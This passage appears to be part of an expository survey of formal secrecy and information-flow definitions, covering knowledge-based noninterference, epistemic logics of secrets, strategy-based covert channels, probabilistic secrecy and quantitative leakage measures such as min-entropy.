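Suppose x is secret and y is public. In run 4, x starts as F and y starts as T. Before the output, L has seen nothing, so all four runs are possible, including run 1, where x starts as T. After the output T, runs 1 and 4 are still possible, so L cannot tell how x started. The same reasoning applies to the other runs, so the program satisfies the definition. L knows the final value of x, which is a copy of y, but the definition covers only initial values.

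Now suppose y is secret and x is public. On run 3, x starts as T and the output is F. Only runs 2 and 3 have that output, and y starts as F in both. L can rule out that y started as T, so the program fails.

Balliu and colleagues prove that absence of knowledge is equivalent to noninterference for these programs. Here noninterference means that any two runs with the same initial public values produce the same sequence of outputs.

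- Suppose noninterference holds, and stop a run that started from public values v at any point. For any secret u, the run that starts from v and u produces the same sequence of outputs. At some point it has therefore produced exactly the outputs L has seen so far, so L thinks u possible.
- Suppose absence of knowledge holds, and take two runs with the same public values but different secrets. At each point of the first run, L must think the second run's secret possible. The program is deterministic, so only the second run starts from that secret and those public values. The second run must therefore, at some point, have produced exactly the outputs L has seen. Every beginning of the first run's output sequence is then also a beginning of the second's. The same holds with the runs exchanged, so the two sequences are equal.

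The second step works only if the program is deterministic. If the program could flip a coin, L might consider a secret possible because one outcome of the coin would give the output L saw, even though another outcome would give a different output. This happens with the masked bit when the mask is random.

The language in this paper has no random choices, and every variable, including any mask, is either secret or public. Balliu and colleagues consider a program with two secret bits, h1 and h2, where h1 masks h2. The program outputs h2 if h1 is false and the opposite of h2 if h1 is true. It fails the secrecy condition because its output reveals whether the two bits are equal, though it reveals neither bit by itself.

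The program passes if the policy releases the answer to "does h1 equal h2?". L must then consider possible every initial secret that gives the same answer as the actual one, but may rule out the rest. This avoids the difficulty with the cards, because a policy that releases an answer also releases everything that follows from it.

A program is secure only if the policy releases everything the program's output reveals about the secret h. A program that outputs 1 if h = 0 and 2 otherwise is secure if the policy releases whether h is zero. It is insecure if the policy releases only whether h is negative, because 0 and 1 are both non-negative but produce different outputs.

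Because the logic includes time, a policy can also specify when a release happens. In one example, a program sells a piece of data that must stay secret until the customer has paid at least its cost.

### Secrecy as an operator

None of these definitions requires anyone to regard the protected facts as secrets. H always knows the facts local to it, but it need not care whether L learns them. Balliu and colleagues' programs have secret variables but no secret-holder. Some logicians instead introduce an operator for "φ is a's secret" and ask what it should mean.

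An obvious candidate definition of secrecy is that H knows φ and L does not (K_H φ ∧ ¬K_L φ). With more agents, the condition is that H alone knows φ. Xiong (2026), in *独知逻辑与秘密逻辑* (roughly, "The Logic of Exclusive Knowledge and the Logic of Secrets"), calls this exclusive knowledge and distinguishes it from having a secret. An agent has a secret when it *knows* that it alone knows φ. Xiong and Ågotnes (2023), in *The logic of secrets and the interpolation rule*, had already defined secrets this way.

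In Xiong's example, a man sets the PIN of his bank card without noticing that an onlooker behind him is watching. The PIN is neither man's secret, because they both know it. The onlooker's secret is that he knows the PIN. If the onlooker had looked away, only the man would know the PIN, but it would still not be his secret in Xiong's sense if he suspected that someone had seen it.

Aldini, Fazio and colleagues (2024), in *The Logical Art of Keeping a True Secret*, add intention. In their logic, agent a keeps φ secret from agent b when three things hold:

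- a knows φ;
- a believes that b does not know φ;
- a intends that φ be true and that b not know it.

The third condition separates keeping a secret from merely not mentioning something, which might be an oversight. It also rules out some perverse strategies. Aldini and colleagues imagine a machine that guards the private key of a Bitcoin wallet. If the machine intended only that b not know the key, it could destroy the wallet or erase the only copy of the key. The second condition requires only belief, because a cannot observe what b knows, so a can be keeping φ secret, in this sense, from someone who already knows it. This analysis captures what the secret-holder is trying to do, but a security proof also has to establish that b does not know φ.

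Wang (2026), in *A Logic of Secrecy on Simplicial Models*, keeps the ignorance condition but replaces the intention condition with a list. The models are simplicial complexes, in which each agent has its own colour and each local state is a vertex in its agent's colour. A global state joins one vertex of each colour, forming an edge for two agents or a triangle for three. As before, an agent knows what is true in every global state that contains its present local state.

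Each local state of an agent a has a list of designated secrets, each of which is the set of global states in which some fact is true. The formula S_a φ is true when a knows φ and the set of global states where φ is true is on the list for a's current local state. A fact can be on the list for a local state only if, in every global state containing that local state, every other agent considers it possible that the fact is false.

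Wang's main example has two agents. Agent a can be in local state u0, u1 or u2, and agent b in w1, w2 or w3. All nine combinations are possible, and a fact p is true in four of them.

| | w1 | w2 | w3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **u0** | p | p | p |
| **u1** | p | not p | not p |
| **u2** | not p | not p | not p |

Agent a knows p in state u0, because p is true throughout the row. Agent b never knows p, because every column contains a state where p is false. So p may be on a's list at u0, and if it is, S_a p is true there.

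The condition "a knows p and b does not" leaves out two parts of this. One is that a knows that b is ignorant. Suppose p were also true in the bottom left cell. Then b would know p in state w1 but not in w2. With a in u0 and b in w2, a would know p and b would not, but a could not tell whether b was in w1, so p could not be on a's list at u0. Wang attributes the plain condition to Xiong and Ågotnes, but their definition also requires a to know that the others are ignorant, so this part is not new.

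The designation is new. If p is not on the list, it is not a secret, even when a knows p, b does not, and a knows that b does not. This fits ordinary usage, since people know many things about themselves that others don't know and that nobody would call secrets.

However, designating a fact as secret adds no protection. In a variant of the example, p and r are both secrets of a, while "p and r" is not, but only because it is not on the list. Agent b still cannot know the conjunction, because b would then know p.

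Like Halpern and O'Neill's analyst, Wang works with a list of facts to protect, but Wang's list depends on the local state of the secrets' owner, a. The owner therefore always knows whether φ is one of its secrets, so S_a φ is itself local to a. An agent also cannot have a secret that is local to another agent, because the other agent would know it.

The condition on the list applies to each of the other agents separately. In the masked-bit example, the value of h can therefore be a secret even if two other agents, one holding k and one seeing l, could find it by combining what they know. Wang leaves secrecy against such coalitions to future work.

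## What changes when the agents can act on the system?

In most of the examples so far, H has a secret and L watches. In a real system, both also choose their actions. H, or a program running in H's name, may choose inputs that encode a message in the outputs L sees. L may choose queries whose answers together reveal the secret. In either case, a proof of secrecy that is correct for passive agents can fail.

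### A secret-holder that signals

Wittbold and Johnson published the standard example in 1990. In the simplified version that Halpern and O'Neill give, each round has three steps:

1. The system picks a bit y unpredictably and shows it to H.
2. H enters a bit i.
3. L sees l = i XOR y.

This is the masked bit again, with i as the secret and y as the mask, so L cannot tell what H entered. More rounds don't help L, because any sequence of H's inputs could have produced any sequence of outputs to L, with y equal to i XOR l in each round. The system therefore satisfies generalized noninterference, which protects H's inputs.

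But H sees the mask before choosing its input. To send L a bit x, H enters x XOR y, and L then sees

(x XOR y) XOR y = x.

If x = 1, for example, H enters 1 when y = 0 and 0 when y = 1, and L sees 1 in both cases. H can send a message of any length this way, one bit per round and without errors. L can read the whole message without knowing any of H's inputs, so a definition that protects only inputs doesn't rule out this leak.

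The culprit is usually a Trojan horse, a program that an attacker has planted among H's software. It may have found the message x in a file that the XOR system never handles. O'Neill, Clarkson and Chong point out in *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs* that the message is then neither an input to the system nor the initial value of any of its variables, so protecting the inputs and initial values does not protect the message.

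H can also leak a secret without meaning to. Clark and Hunt (2008), in *Non-Interference for Deterministic Interactive Programs*, give an example they credit to David Sands. Alice gives a website her card number x, simplified here to a single bit. The site picks a random bit k and sends her k XOR x as a "special offer" code. When she enters the code to claim her discount, the site XORs it with k and sends the result, x, to Bob. Alice could have entered either bit as the code, so whatever Bob sees is compatible with everything she might have entered. But she enters the code she was given in four of the eight possible runs, and in all four Bob gets her card number.

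### Keeping the strategy secret

Wittbold and Johnson's remedy is to protect H's strategy, the rule H uses to pick its next input from what it has seen and done so far. A system satisfies nondeducibility on strategies when every view L can have is compatible with every strategy H can follow. In *The Complexity of Synchronous Notions of Information Flow Security*, Cassez, van der Meyden and Zhang (2014) express this condition by requiring that any two strategies of H give L the same set of possible views.

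In a single round of the XOR system, H has four strategies.

| H's strategy | Input if y = 0 | Input if y = 1 | What L can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| always enter 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| always enter 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| copy y | 0 | 1 | only 0 |
| reverse y | 1 | 0 | only 1 |

If L sees 1, it knows that H did not copy y, so the system fails. To read a message, L must also know that H copies y to send 0 and reverses it to send 1. The definition doesn't require L to know this code. The system fails because two strategies affect L's view differently, which is all H and L need to agree on a code.

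Clark and Hunt compare this system with a variant in which H enters i before it sees y. H can't copy or reverse a bit it hasn't seen, so only the first two strategies in the table remain, and L can see either bit under both. The variant therefore passes, which is the right result because H can't control what L sees.

Nondeducibility on strategies implies nondeducibility on inputs, since H can always follow the "blind" strategy of entering a fixed sequence whatever it sees. The XOR system shows that the converse fails.

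Halpern and O'Neill argue that the fault lies in the model rather than in generalized noninterference, because the model assumes that a record of inputs and outputs captures everything relevant about H. H's local state should contain everything H has access to, including any strategy it is carrying out. Once the strategy is part of H's local state, we can define a function f that returns it, and nondeducibility on strategies becomes synchronous f-secrecy. "H is copying y" is then an H-local fact, and L must not learn whether it is true. Gray and Syverson's probabilistic version also fits this scheme.

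Protecting H's strategy correctly rejects the XOR system and accepts the harmless variant, where H sees y too late to use it. Protecting H's inputs alone accepts both systems. Protecting H's whole record, inputs and outputs together, rejects both, because an L that sees 0 knows that i = y, and H's record contains both bits in either system.

### When inputs are enough

O'Neill and colleagues apply the idea to ordinary programs that read inputs and write outputs as they run. They require that if L can see a certain sequence of events when H follows one strategy, L can also see it when H follows any other, provided that L's own strategy stays the same. For example, a program fails this condition if it reads x from H, loops forever if x = 0, and otherwise outputs 1 to L. L can't observe that the program is looping, but if it sees the 1, it knows that H did not enter 0.

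Strategies make proofs harder, partly because there are more strategies than inputs. Clark and Hunt prove that we can ignore strategies when the program is deterministic, and assume instead that each user writes a list of inputs in advance and the program takes the next item whenever it needs one. Intuitively, a user who is allowed to see enough can predict every output of a deterministic program, so they gain nothing by waiting to react.

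The proof replaces strategies with lists of inputs. Suppose two strategies of H produce different views for L, while L follows the same deterministic strategy both times. (Clark and Hunt show separately that allowing random choices in strategies reveals no further leaks.) A deterministic program with deterministic strategies has only one run, so we can copy each user's inputs from that run into a list, and the program repeats the run when given these lists. L's inputs may differ between the two runs, but only after L has seen a difference, so we can use L's list from the first run in both. H's two lists therefore produce different views for L, as the two strategies did.

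One of Clark and Hunt's programs has such a leak. It reads a bit from H and, if the bit is 0, reads an input from L and ignores it. It then reads the next input from L and sends it back. If L's list of inputs begins 0, 1, L gets back 1 when H entered 0, and 0 when H entered 1. This leak can be found without considering strategies. The XOR system and the discount code differ because each draws a random bit and shows H something that depends on it.

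Cassez and colleagues report that protecting inputs is also equivalent to protecting strategies in asynchronous systems, where L may not know how many actions H has taken. Strategies can still need separate protection in systems without a clock. O'Neill and colleagues' users cannot see the time, but L can count H's inputs because the XOR program waits for H before each output to L.

Nondeterminism causes a further difficulty because it can be either random noise that a designer adds on purpose, as with a mask, or a choice that the designer has left open. For example, a program that reads x from H and then outputs either 0 or 1 to L is secure if a coin toss determines the output, but not if the output in the finished system depends on x. To prevent such "refinement attacks", O'Neill and colleagues require that the program leak nothing however its open choices are settled before it starts.

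Clark and Hunt object that this stricter condition no longer distinguishes the XOR program from its harmless variant. If y is fixed in advance, l depends on i in both programs, so both fail the condition. The objection is fair, but it applies only to choices the designer leaves open. O'Neill and colleagues have a separate command for coin tosses, with its own condition, which the XOR program satisfies if y is a fair coin toss that H never sees.

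### The cost of checking

Cassez and colleagues work out how hard it is to check these conditions on a finite-state machine where H and L both act on every tick of a shared clock.

| Condition | Difficulty of checking |
|---|---|
| nondeducibility on inputs | PSPACE-complete |
| nondeducibility on strategies | EXPSPACE-complete |
| restrictiveness | polynomial time |

A PSPACE-complete problem is among the hardest that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. EXPSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with exponential memory.

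Their algorithm checks inputs by building up a view of L and a sequence of H's inputs one step at a time, tracking which states the machine could be in given both. If no states remain, L's view rules out H's sequence, and the machine fails the check. The search can take up to n × 2ⁿ steps for a machine with n states, but the algorithm needs to store only its current position.

To check strategies, the algorithm looks for a strategy of H that makes some view of L impossible. Cassez and colleagues prove that H's best next move depends only on the time and on which states H thinks possible, given that L's view has so far matched the one H is trying to prevent. H may have seen many different things by then, so the algorithm must store a collection of sets of states, one for each thing H might know, which takes exponentially more memory. No algorithm can avoid this in general, because the problem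 is at least as hard as finding a winning strategy in a certain game where one player cannot see the other's moves. In asynchronous systems, checking strategies is only PSPACE-complete.

McCullough's restrictiveness is stricter than nondeducibility on strategies and much easier to check. It requires that states can be paired so that paired states look the same to L and stay paired after any action by L, whatever H does in each. Any machine that passes is secure against signalling, but some secure machines fail. In one example, the machine fixes what L will see from then on, either at once if H enters 1 or one step later if H enters 0. L sees the same range of outputs either way, but the states can't be paired as required. A designer could reasonably check restrictiveness first and test for nondeducibility on strategies only if the machine fails.

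No algorithm can correctly decide whether an arbitrary program is secure, since that would solve the halting problem. O'Neill and colleagues give typing rules that accept only secure programs but also reject some secure ones. They adapted the rules from earlier work on programs that take all their input at the start. Although the rules don't refer to strategies, every program they accept is secure against them.

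### An observer that asks twice

L can act too, which makes it an active intruder in the terminology of papers on automata. Suppose L accesses the masked bit through an interface with two queries. Query A returns h XOR k, and query B returns k. The values of h and k stay fixed throughout the run.

Suppose an analyst models this system with L making a single query. There are eight runs, because h, k and the query can each take two values. L's local state consists of its query and the answer.

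| Query | Answer | Values of (h, k) L thinks possible |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | (0, 0), (1, 1) |
| A | 1 | (0, 1), (1, 0) |
| B | 0 | (0, 0), (1, 0) |
| B | 1 | (0, 1), (1, 1) |

Every row contains both values of h, so L never knows h. The analyst's conclusion that the system is safe is therefore true for an observer who asks once. But an observer who asks A and then B has both the output and the mask, which together reveal h, as we saw earlier.

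Protecting H's strategy would not help, because H does nothing here after the start. Nondeducibility is not the problem either, because it correctly rules out the system once the model includes runs with two queries.

Extra runs in a model can hide a leak by making L seem less certain than it is, as the jammed mask showed. The effect of a missing run depends on what L would have seen on it. If L has the same local state on a run the model includes, omitting the missing run makes L's information set too small, and the analyst may see a leak where there is none. If L's local state occurs only on missing runs, the analyst never examines what L knows in that state. This happened here because no run with one query gives L two answers.

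A model should therefore include every sequence of queries that the real system would answer. If the system shuts down after one answer, the model with eight runs is accurate and h is safe. The model must also correctly describe what happens between queries. If the system draws a new mask each time, A returns h XOR k₁ and B returns k₂, and the two answers together reveal nothing about h. Halpern and O'Neill remark that translating a protocol into runs is often worth the trouble because it makes the analyst think about which features matter. Here, the analyst would have to ask how long the mask lasts.

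L's strategies need no special treatment of this kind because L's local state already records its queries and the answers. Two strategies that lead to the same record leave L with the same information set, so the model only has to include all the queries L could make. H's strategy is different because L can't see it but may learn about it from the outputs.

The choice of queries also affects how much L can learn. Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, measures a system's leakage by the most information an observer could gain with any strategy, and proves that the observer never needs to choose at random. For each strategy, L could have a number of different views, depending on what H does. In a deterministic system, the leakage in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the largest such number over all of L's strategies.

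Suppose H can ring a bell at most once in 1,023 steps and L hears it. L has 1,024 possible views, so the system leaks at most 10 bits. If H instead shows L a bit of its choice at every step, L has 2¹⁰²³ possible views, and the system can leak 1,023 bits. Mestel proves that the leakage of every deterministic finite-state system grows with running time either logarithmically, as in the first case, or linearly, as in the second. A polynomial-time algorithm can determine which. Mestel regards logarithmic growth as safe and linear growth as dangerous. This is a sensible way to judge a channel for smuggling out large files, but it can miss the leak of a small secret. If the secret is when the bell rang, 10 bits are enough to reveal it.

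### Leaks that help an attacker

In *Information Security as Strategic (In)effectivity*, Jamroga and Tabatabaei (2016) think that definitions of secrecy should depend on what L can do with the information. In their main example, H's bank identifies telephone customers by asking for their mother's maiden name. If H mentions this name in a blog post, a reader can get into her account. Mentioning her grandmother's maiden name instead is probably harmless. The names themselves don't show which one is dangerous, so an analyst who lists the secrets has to know this already. Jamroga and Tabatabaei want to derive it from what the system is for.

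The definition starts with a goal for the system, such as keeping L out of H's account, and assumes that L wants the opposite. The system is *effectively secure* if L has no strategy that is certain to defeat the goal. A system can fail this test for reasons unrelated to information. For example, if the bank gave every caller access to the account, L could get in without learning anything.

Jamroga and Tabatabaei isolate the role of information by comparing the system with an idealized version. In this version, every action has the same effects as in the original, but L can no longer tell some of its observations apart. The idealized version merges observations only as far as noninterference requires, and Jamroga and Tabatabaei prove that there is only one such minimal merging. The system is *effectively information-secure* if L can be certain of success in both versions or in neither.

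In their model of the bank, the mother's maiden name is one of two names, and L loses if it gives the wrong one. Both blog posts violate noninterference, because L can read what H has published. After the post about the grandmother, L still has no strategy that is sure to work, just as in the idealized version, so the leak doesn't count. After the post about the mother, L is sure to get in, though it would not be in the idealized version, so this leak counts.

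The definition has the appeal of ignoring harmless leaks, but it also ignores some serious ones, because it considers only strategies that are certain to succeed. A post that narrowed a thousand possible names down to two would not count as a leak, even though L could then guess right half the time. A system that tosses a coin and publishes the mother's name if it lands heads would not count as leaking either. L would know the name in half of all cases, but no strategy would work in every case. Nondeducibility counts both as leaks. Jamroga and Tabatabaei compare L's abilities only at the start of a run, and they mention work on a version that compares them at every state. That version should detect the leak in the coin-toss system, since L is certain to succeed once the name is published.

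The result also depends on whose goal the analyst considers. Jamroga and Tabatabaei note that publishing H's maternal grandmother's maiden name could endanger H's mother if she too banks by telephone. The post is then harmful if the goal is to protect the mother's account, even though it is harmless if the goal is to protect H's. H might also not want strangers to know about her family, whatever they could do with the information.

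## What leaks through likelihood when nothing is ruled out?

An observer can be almost certain of a secret without being able to rule out any other value. Halpern and O'Neill illustrate this with a system that cosmic rays occasionally disturb. At time 1, H picks a word at random from a vocabulary of n words and types it. At time 2, the system shows L the same word with probability 1 − ε. With probability ε, a cosmic ray strikes and the system instead shows L a random word from the vocabulary, which may be the one H typed. H never learns what L saw.

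Let n be 1,000 and ε be 0.01. There are 1,000 runs without a cosmic ray and 1,000,000 with one, because a cosmic ray allows any typed word to appear with any shown word. L can therefore never rule out any typed word, and synchronous secrecy holds. Let x be the word on L's screen. We can then compare two probabilities.

- H typed x and L sees x: 0.99/1,000 + 0.01/1,000² = 0.00099001. The first term covers the run without a ray, and the second covers the run where the ray happens to leave x in place.
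- L sees x, whatever H typed: 0.99/1,000 + 1,000 × 0.01/1,000² = 0.001.

Dividing the first by the second gives

P(H typed x | L sees x) = 0.99001,

or 1 − ε + ε/n in general. L's probability for the true word usually rises from 0.001 to about 0.990. Each of the other 999 words keeps a probability of 0.00001, which is enough to satisfy a possibilistic definition.

### Secrecy as independence

To catch such leaks, Halpern and O'Neill put a probability measure μ on the runs. L's probability for a fact about the present is then the share of probability, among the runs that pass through L's information set, that belongs to runs where the fact holds. Write μ_(r,m)(A) for the probability L gives, at the point (r, m), to being at one of the points in A. H maintains *probabilistic synchronous secrecy* with respect to L when, for all runs r, r′ and r″ and every time m,

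μ_(r,m)(I_H(r″, m)) = μ_(r′,m)(I_H(r″, m)).

In other words, L gives each possible state of H the same probability at time m, whatever L has seen by then. *Run-based probabilistic secrecy* makes the same demand of whole runs. For all points (r, m), (r′, m′) and (r″, m″),

μ(R(I_H(r″, m″)) | R(I_L(r, m))) = μ(R(I_H(r″, m″)) | R(I_L(r′, m′))).

The masked bit satisfies both conditions if the mask is fair. Suppose h is 0 with probability 0.7 and k is a fair coin toss. The runs r1 and r4, where l = 0, have probabilities 0.35 and 0.15, so L assigns h = 0 a probability of 0.7 when it sees 0. The same calculation with r2 and r3 gives 0.7 when L sees 1. The biased mask from earlier, which is 0 with probability 0.99, fails both conditions. If h is equally likely to be 0 or 1, L's probability for h = 0 is 0.99 after one output and 0.01 after the other.

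In a synchronous system, L's possible states at a given time divide the runs into groups. If H is in state s with the same probability c in every group, the overall probability is also c, because it is a weighted average of the group probabilities. L's posterior probability therefore equals its prior, and the states of L and H are independent. In 1949, Claude Shannon required this of a perfect cipher, with the message as the secret and the ciphertext as the observation.

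Independence is symmetric, so H keeps its state secret from L exactly when L keeps its state secret from H. McLean's complaint that nondeducibility describes sharing and not flow applies here too. Halpern and O'Neill prove the symmetry for run-based secrecy when the system is synchronous or both agents have perfect recall. If neither assumption holds, the symmetry can fail. It fails, for example, when we add probabilities to the earlier three-run system, where each pair again gives L's state and then H's.

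- run 1, probability 2/5: (X, A)
- run 2, probability 1/5: (X, B), (Y, A)
- run 3, probability 2/5: (Y, A)

Whether L is in X or Y, it assigns probability 1 to the run including A and 1/3 to the run including B, so H maintains run-based probabilistic secrecy. But H assigns probability 3/5 to the run including X when H is in A, and probability 1 when H is in B, so L does not keep its own state secret. L's probability that the run includes B also rises from a prior of 1/5 to 1/3 whichever state L is in. This is possible because X and Y both occur on run 2, so L's states do not divide the runs into separate groups.

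A probabilistic analogue of total secrecy also exists, but it cannot hold in a synchronous system and seldom makes sense in others. For example, suppose a fair coin chooses between run r1, in which the agent wakes once, and run r2, in which it wakes twice. The measure on runs gives the two awakenings in r2 a total probability of 1/2 but doesn't determine how to split it between them.

Probabilistic secrecy is stricter than possibilistic secrecy as long as an observer at any point assigns that point positive probability. Any state H can have then has positive probability in at least one state of L. By the definition, it must also have positive probability in all the other relevant states of L, so L can't rule it out. The condition matters because a possible event can have probability zero. If h = 2 has probability zero and is possible only when l = 0, an observer who sees l = 1 can rule out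 h = 2 even though no probabilities change.

With perfect recall and synchrony, the two probabilistic conditions are equivalent, as the possibilistic ones were. Both can also be stated in terms of facts. H maintains probabilistic synchronous secrecy exactly when L gives each H-local fact the same probability at time m on every run. The corresponding claim for run-based secrecy requires H to have perfect recall and concerns ◇φ, the statement that φ holds at some time in the run.

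A variant of the masked bit, equivalent to one of Halpern and O'Neill's examples, shows why. At time 0, H holds a fair bit h and L holds a fair bit k. At time 1, H forgets h and holds h XOR k, while L still remembers k. L learns nothing about either of H's bits on its own, so run-based probabilistic secrecy holds. But let φ be true at time 0 if H holds 0, and at time 1 if H holds 1. If k = 0, H's bit never changes, so φ is certain to hold at some time. If k = 1, the bit flips, and φ holds at some time with probability 1/2. L knows how H's two states are related, but the definition applies only to one state of H at a time. If H remembered both bits, its state at time 1 would reveal the relation, and secrecy would correctly fail.

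### When nobody knows the prior

The calculation for the cosmic-ray system was based on the assumption that H picks every word with equal probability. In practice, people use some words more often than others, and Halpern and O'Neill point out that a teenager's choice of words differs from an adult's. An analyst may know exactly how often cosmic rays strike but have no idea how likely H is to type a given word.

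In an *adversarial probability system*, a nondeterministic choice comes first and chance determines the rest. The first choice divides the runs into cells, each with its own probability measure. The cosmic-ray system can have one cell for each word H might type. The cell for x contains one run without a ray, with probability 0.99, and 1,000 runs with a ray, with probability 0.00001 each. The system assigns no probability to the choice of cell. The cells could also represent types of speaker, if the analyst knows each type's distribution over words but not which type H is.

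H's choice is secret in such a system if it is secret under every prior, meaning every way of assigning probabilities to the cells. That sounds hard to check, since there are infinitely many priors, but an idea from statistics makes it manageable. Suppose a coin is either fair or double-headed, and it lands heads 1,000 times in a row. The probability of this is 1 if the coin is double-headed and 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰ if it is fair. The tosses are overwhelming evidence for the double-headed coin, even though nobody can say how probable that hypothesis is without a prior. If its prior probability is α, its posterior probability is

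α / (α + (1 − α)/2¹⁰⁰⁰).

L *obtains no evidence for the initial choice* when, given L's own choice, each observation L can make is equally probable under every choice the others could have made. Halpern and O'Neill's printed definition is slightly too weak because it compares only choices that could have led to the observation. A system that always reveals the others' choice to L would pass, because each observation is compatible with only one choice and there is nothing to compare. Their proof uses the stronger condition given here.

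By Theorem 4.13, L obtains no evidence exactly when the others' choices are secret from L under every prior that makes their choices independent of L's. Without that independence, L could learn about H's choice just by making its own, for example if the two had agreed on a plan. The theorem applies if the system is synchronous or L has perfect recall.

- Suppose an observation o has the same probability c under every choice x. For any prior π, Bayes' rule gives P(x | o) = π(x)c / Σ π(x′)c = π(x), so L learns nothing.
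- Suppose P(x | o) = π(x) for some prior π that gives every choice a positive probability. Then P(o | x) = P(x | o)P(o)/π(x) = P(o), which doesn't depend on x, so o is no evidence.

The second step needs only one prior, so an analyst who proves secrecy under a uniform prior on a finite set of choices has proved it under every other prior on that set. The choice of a uniform prior in the cosmic-ray example did not affect the result, since the system would also have failed with any other prior that gave every word a positive probability.

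How much L ends up believing does depend on the prior. The word x appears on L's screen with probability 0.99001 if H typed it and 0.00001 if H typed something else, so seeing x multiplies the odds in its favour by 99,001. If H types x only once in a million times, L's probability for x rises to about 0.09. (Differential privacy, which a later section covers, sets a limit on ratios of this kind.)

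The masked bit passes if the mask is fair, because l = 0 then has probability 1/2 whether h is 0 or 1. If the distribution of k is unknown, the value of k becomes part of the initial choice. Some priors then make k almost always 0, and h is no longer secret. A proof of secrecy needs assumptions about the noise that protects H, though not about how H behaves.

Private information retrieval, which Chor and colleagues defined in 1998, is a case of secrecy in this sense. A user wants to retrieve one item from a database that exists in several copies, without anyone who sees a query learning which item it is. Suppose two servers hold the same list of bits, and the user wants the bit at position i. The user picks a random set of positions by tossing a fair coin for each one, and asks the first server for the XOR of the bits in that set. The user then adds i to the set, or removes it if it was already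 there, and asks the second server for the XOR of the bits in the new set. The XOR of the two answers is the bit at position i. Each server receives a uniformly random set whatever i is, so neither gets any evidence about i from its own query, although the two together could find i by comparing their queries.

### Strategies that change the odds

The initial choice can also be a strategy. Gray and Syverson (1998), in *A Logical Approach to Multilevel Security of Probabilistic Systems*, consider a trusted system that serves untrusted programs, some of which have access to secrets and others of which should not receive any. They assume the worst case, in which all of these programs are Trojan horses working together to pass secrets through the system. They are not concerned with disloyal people, who could more easily "pass notes in the park".

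In their definition, *probabilistic noninterference*, H and L each follow a strategy that may involve random choices, and the system has a fixed probability for each output given what has happened so far. At each step, the three choose independently. The system is secure when, for every strategy of L, every view v that L could have and any two strategies S and S′ of H,

P(v | H follows S) = P(v | H follows S′).

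This is the requirement that L get no evidence about H's strategy, so Theorem 4.13 applies. By Halpern and O'Neill's Theorem 6.11, probabilistic noninterference is equivalent to keeping H's strategy secret from L under every prior that makes the two agents' strategies independent. In these systems, synchronous and run-based secrecy are equivalent.

Nondeducibility on strategies, from the previous section, is the possibilistic counterpart of probabilistic noninterference, but a system can satisfy it and still let H send messages to L reliably. Suppose H enters a bit at each step and L sees it through a noisy wire that flips each bit with probability 0.01, independently of the others. L could have any view under any strategy, since the wire might have flipped any of the bits, so the system satisfies nondeducibility on strategies. But H can send each bit three times and let L take the majority,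 and L then reads the wrong bit about 3 times in 10,000. Probabilistic noninterference fails at the first step, because L sees a 1 with probability 0.99 if H enters 1 and 0.01 if H enters 0.

Gray and Syverson describe their condition as an ideal. They think real systems are too complex to meet it and still work as intended, and they see it as a step towards definitions that allow a limited flow of information.

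### A common form

Halpern and O'Neill show that possibilistic and probabilistic secrecy are the same definition with different measures of uncertainty. A *plausibility measure* assigns each set of points or runs a value on a scale that need only be partially ordered, and a set is never less plausible than any of its subsets. Secrecy then requires L to give each state of H the same plausibility whatever L has seen. This is possibilistic secrecy if the empty set gets 0 and every other set gets 1, and probabilistic secrecy if the values are probabilities. To handle an unknown prior, a value can list the probabilities that several priors give to the same set. Most of the theorems still hold if the scale has suitable counterparts of addition and multiplication, though symmetry also requires that the order of multiplication not matter. Halpern and O'Neill also suggest a scale with three levels: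 impossible, possible but very unlikely, and likely. Using this scale would reveal the leak in the cosmic-ray system without exact numbers.

### How large is the leak?

Independence is a pass-or-fail test, and even a small leak fails it. If cosmic rays struck in 999 runs out of 1,000, the word on the screen would raise L's probability only from 0.001 to 0.002, yet the system would fail just as it does when L becomes 99 percent sure. Many useful systems, such as password checks and elections that publish their tallies, also have to leak something.

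Research on quantitative information flow tries to measure such leaks. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, starts from the idea that the initial uncertainty about a secret should equal the information leaked plus the uncertainty that remains. Most researchers at the time measured uncertainty by Shannon entropy, which for a secret whose values have probabilities p₁, p₂, … is

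p₁ log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ log₂(1/p₂) + …

The leak is then the *mutual information* between the secret and the observation, meaning the entropy of the secret minus its average entropy once L has seen the output. For the cosmic-ray system:

- initial entropy: log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97 bits;
- remaining entropy: 0.99001 × log₂(1/0.99001) + 999 × 0.00001 × log₂ 100,000 ≈ 0.18 bits;
- mutual information: about 9.79 bits.

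A second system might show L the word in one run in 1,000, at random, and show nothing in the rest. It fails the possibilistic test because L can rule out the other 999 words when the word is shown. But the mutual information is only 0.001 × 9.97, or about 0.01 bits, so the test rejects a system that leaks almost nothing on average, even though it accepts the earlier one, which leaks nearly everything.

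Mutual information is zero exactly when the secret and the observation are independent, so a system leaks nothing by this measure exactly when it satisfies probabilistic secrecy. Smith objects that larger values are a poor guide to whether an attacker can guess the secret. He compares two programs, applied here to a random 64-bit number.

- Program 1 outputs the whole number if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise outputs 1.
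- Program 2 outputs the last 9 bits of the number.

An observer of program 1 learns the entire secret one time in eight, while an observer of program 2 still has to guess 55 bits and succeeds with probability 1/2⁵⁵. Yet program 2 appears slightly worse when measured by mutual information, which is 9 bits for program 2 and about 8.17 bits for program 1.

Smith therefore measures the threat directly. The *vulnerability* of a secret is the probability that L guesses it in one try, which is the probability of its most likely value. After L has seen the output, the vulnerability is the average of this over all possible outputs. The *min-entropy leakage* is

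log₂ (vulnerability after / vulnerability before).

By this measure, program 1 leaks about 61 bits and program 2 leaks 9. If the program is deterministic and the secret is uniformly distributed, the leakage is the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. Mestel counted an observer's views the same way in the previous section.

In the cosmic-ray system, the vulnerability rises from 0.001 to 0.99001, so the leakage is log₂ 990.01, or about 9.95 bits. In the system that rarely reveals the word, L is sure to guess the word one time in 1,000 and otherwise guesses blindly, so the vulnerability is 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.001 = 0.001999.

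| | Cosmic ray | Rare reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Can L ever rule out a word? | no | yes |
| Chance of guessing the word before | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Chance of guessing the word after | 0.990 | 0.002 |
| Mutual information | 9.79 bits | 0.01 bits |
| Min-entropy leakage | 9.95 bits | 1.00 bit |

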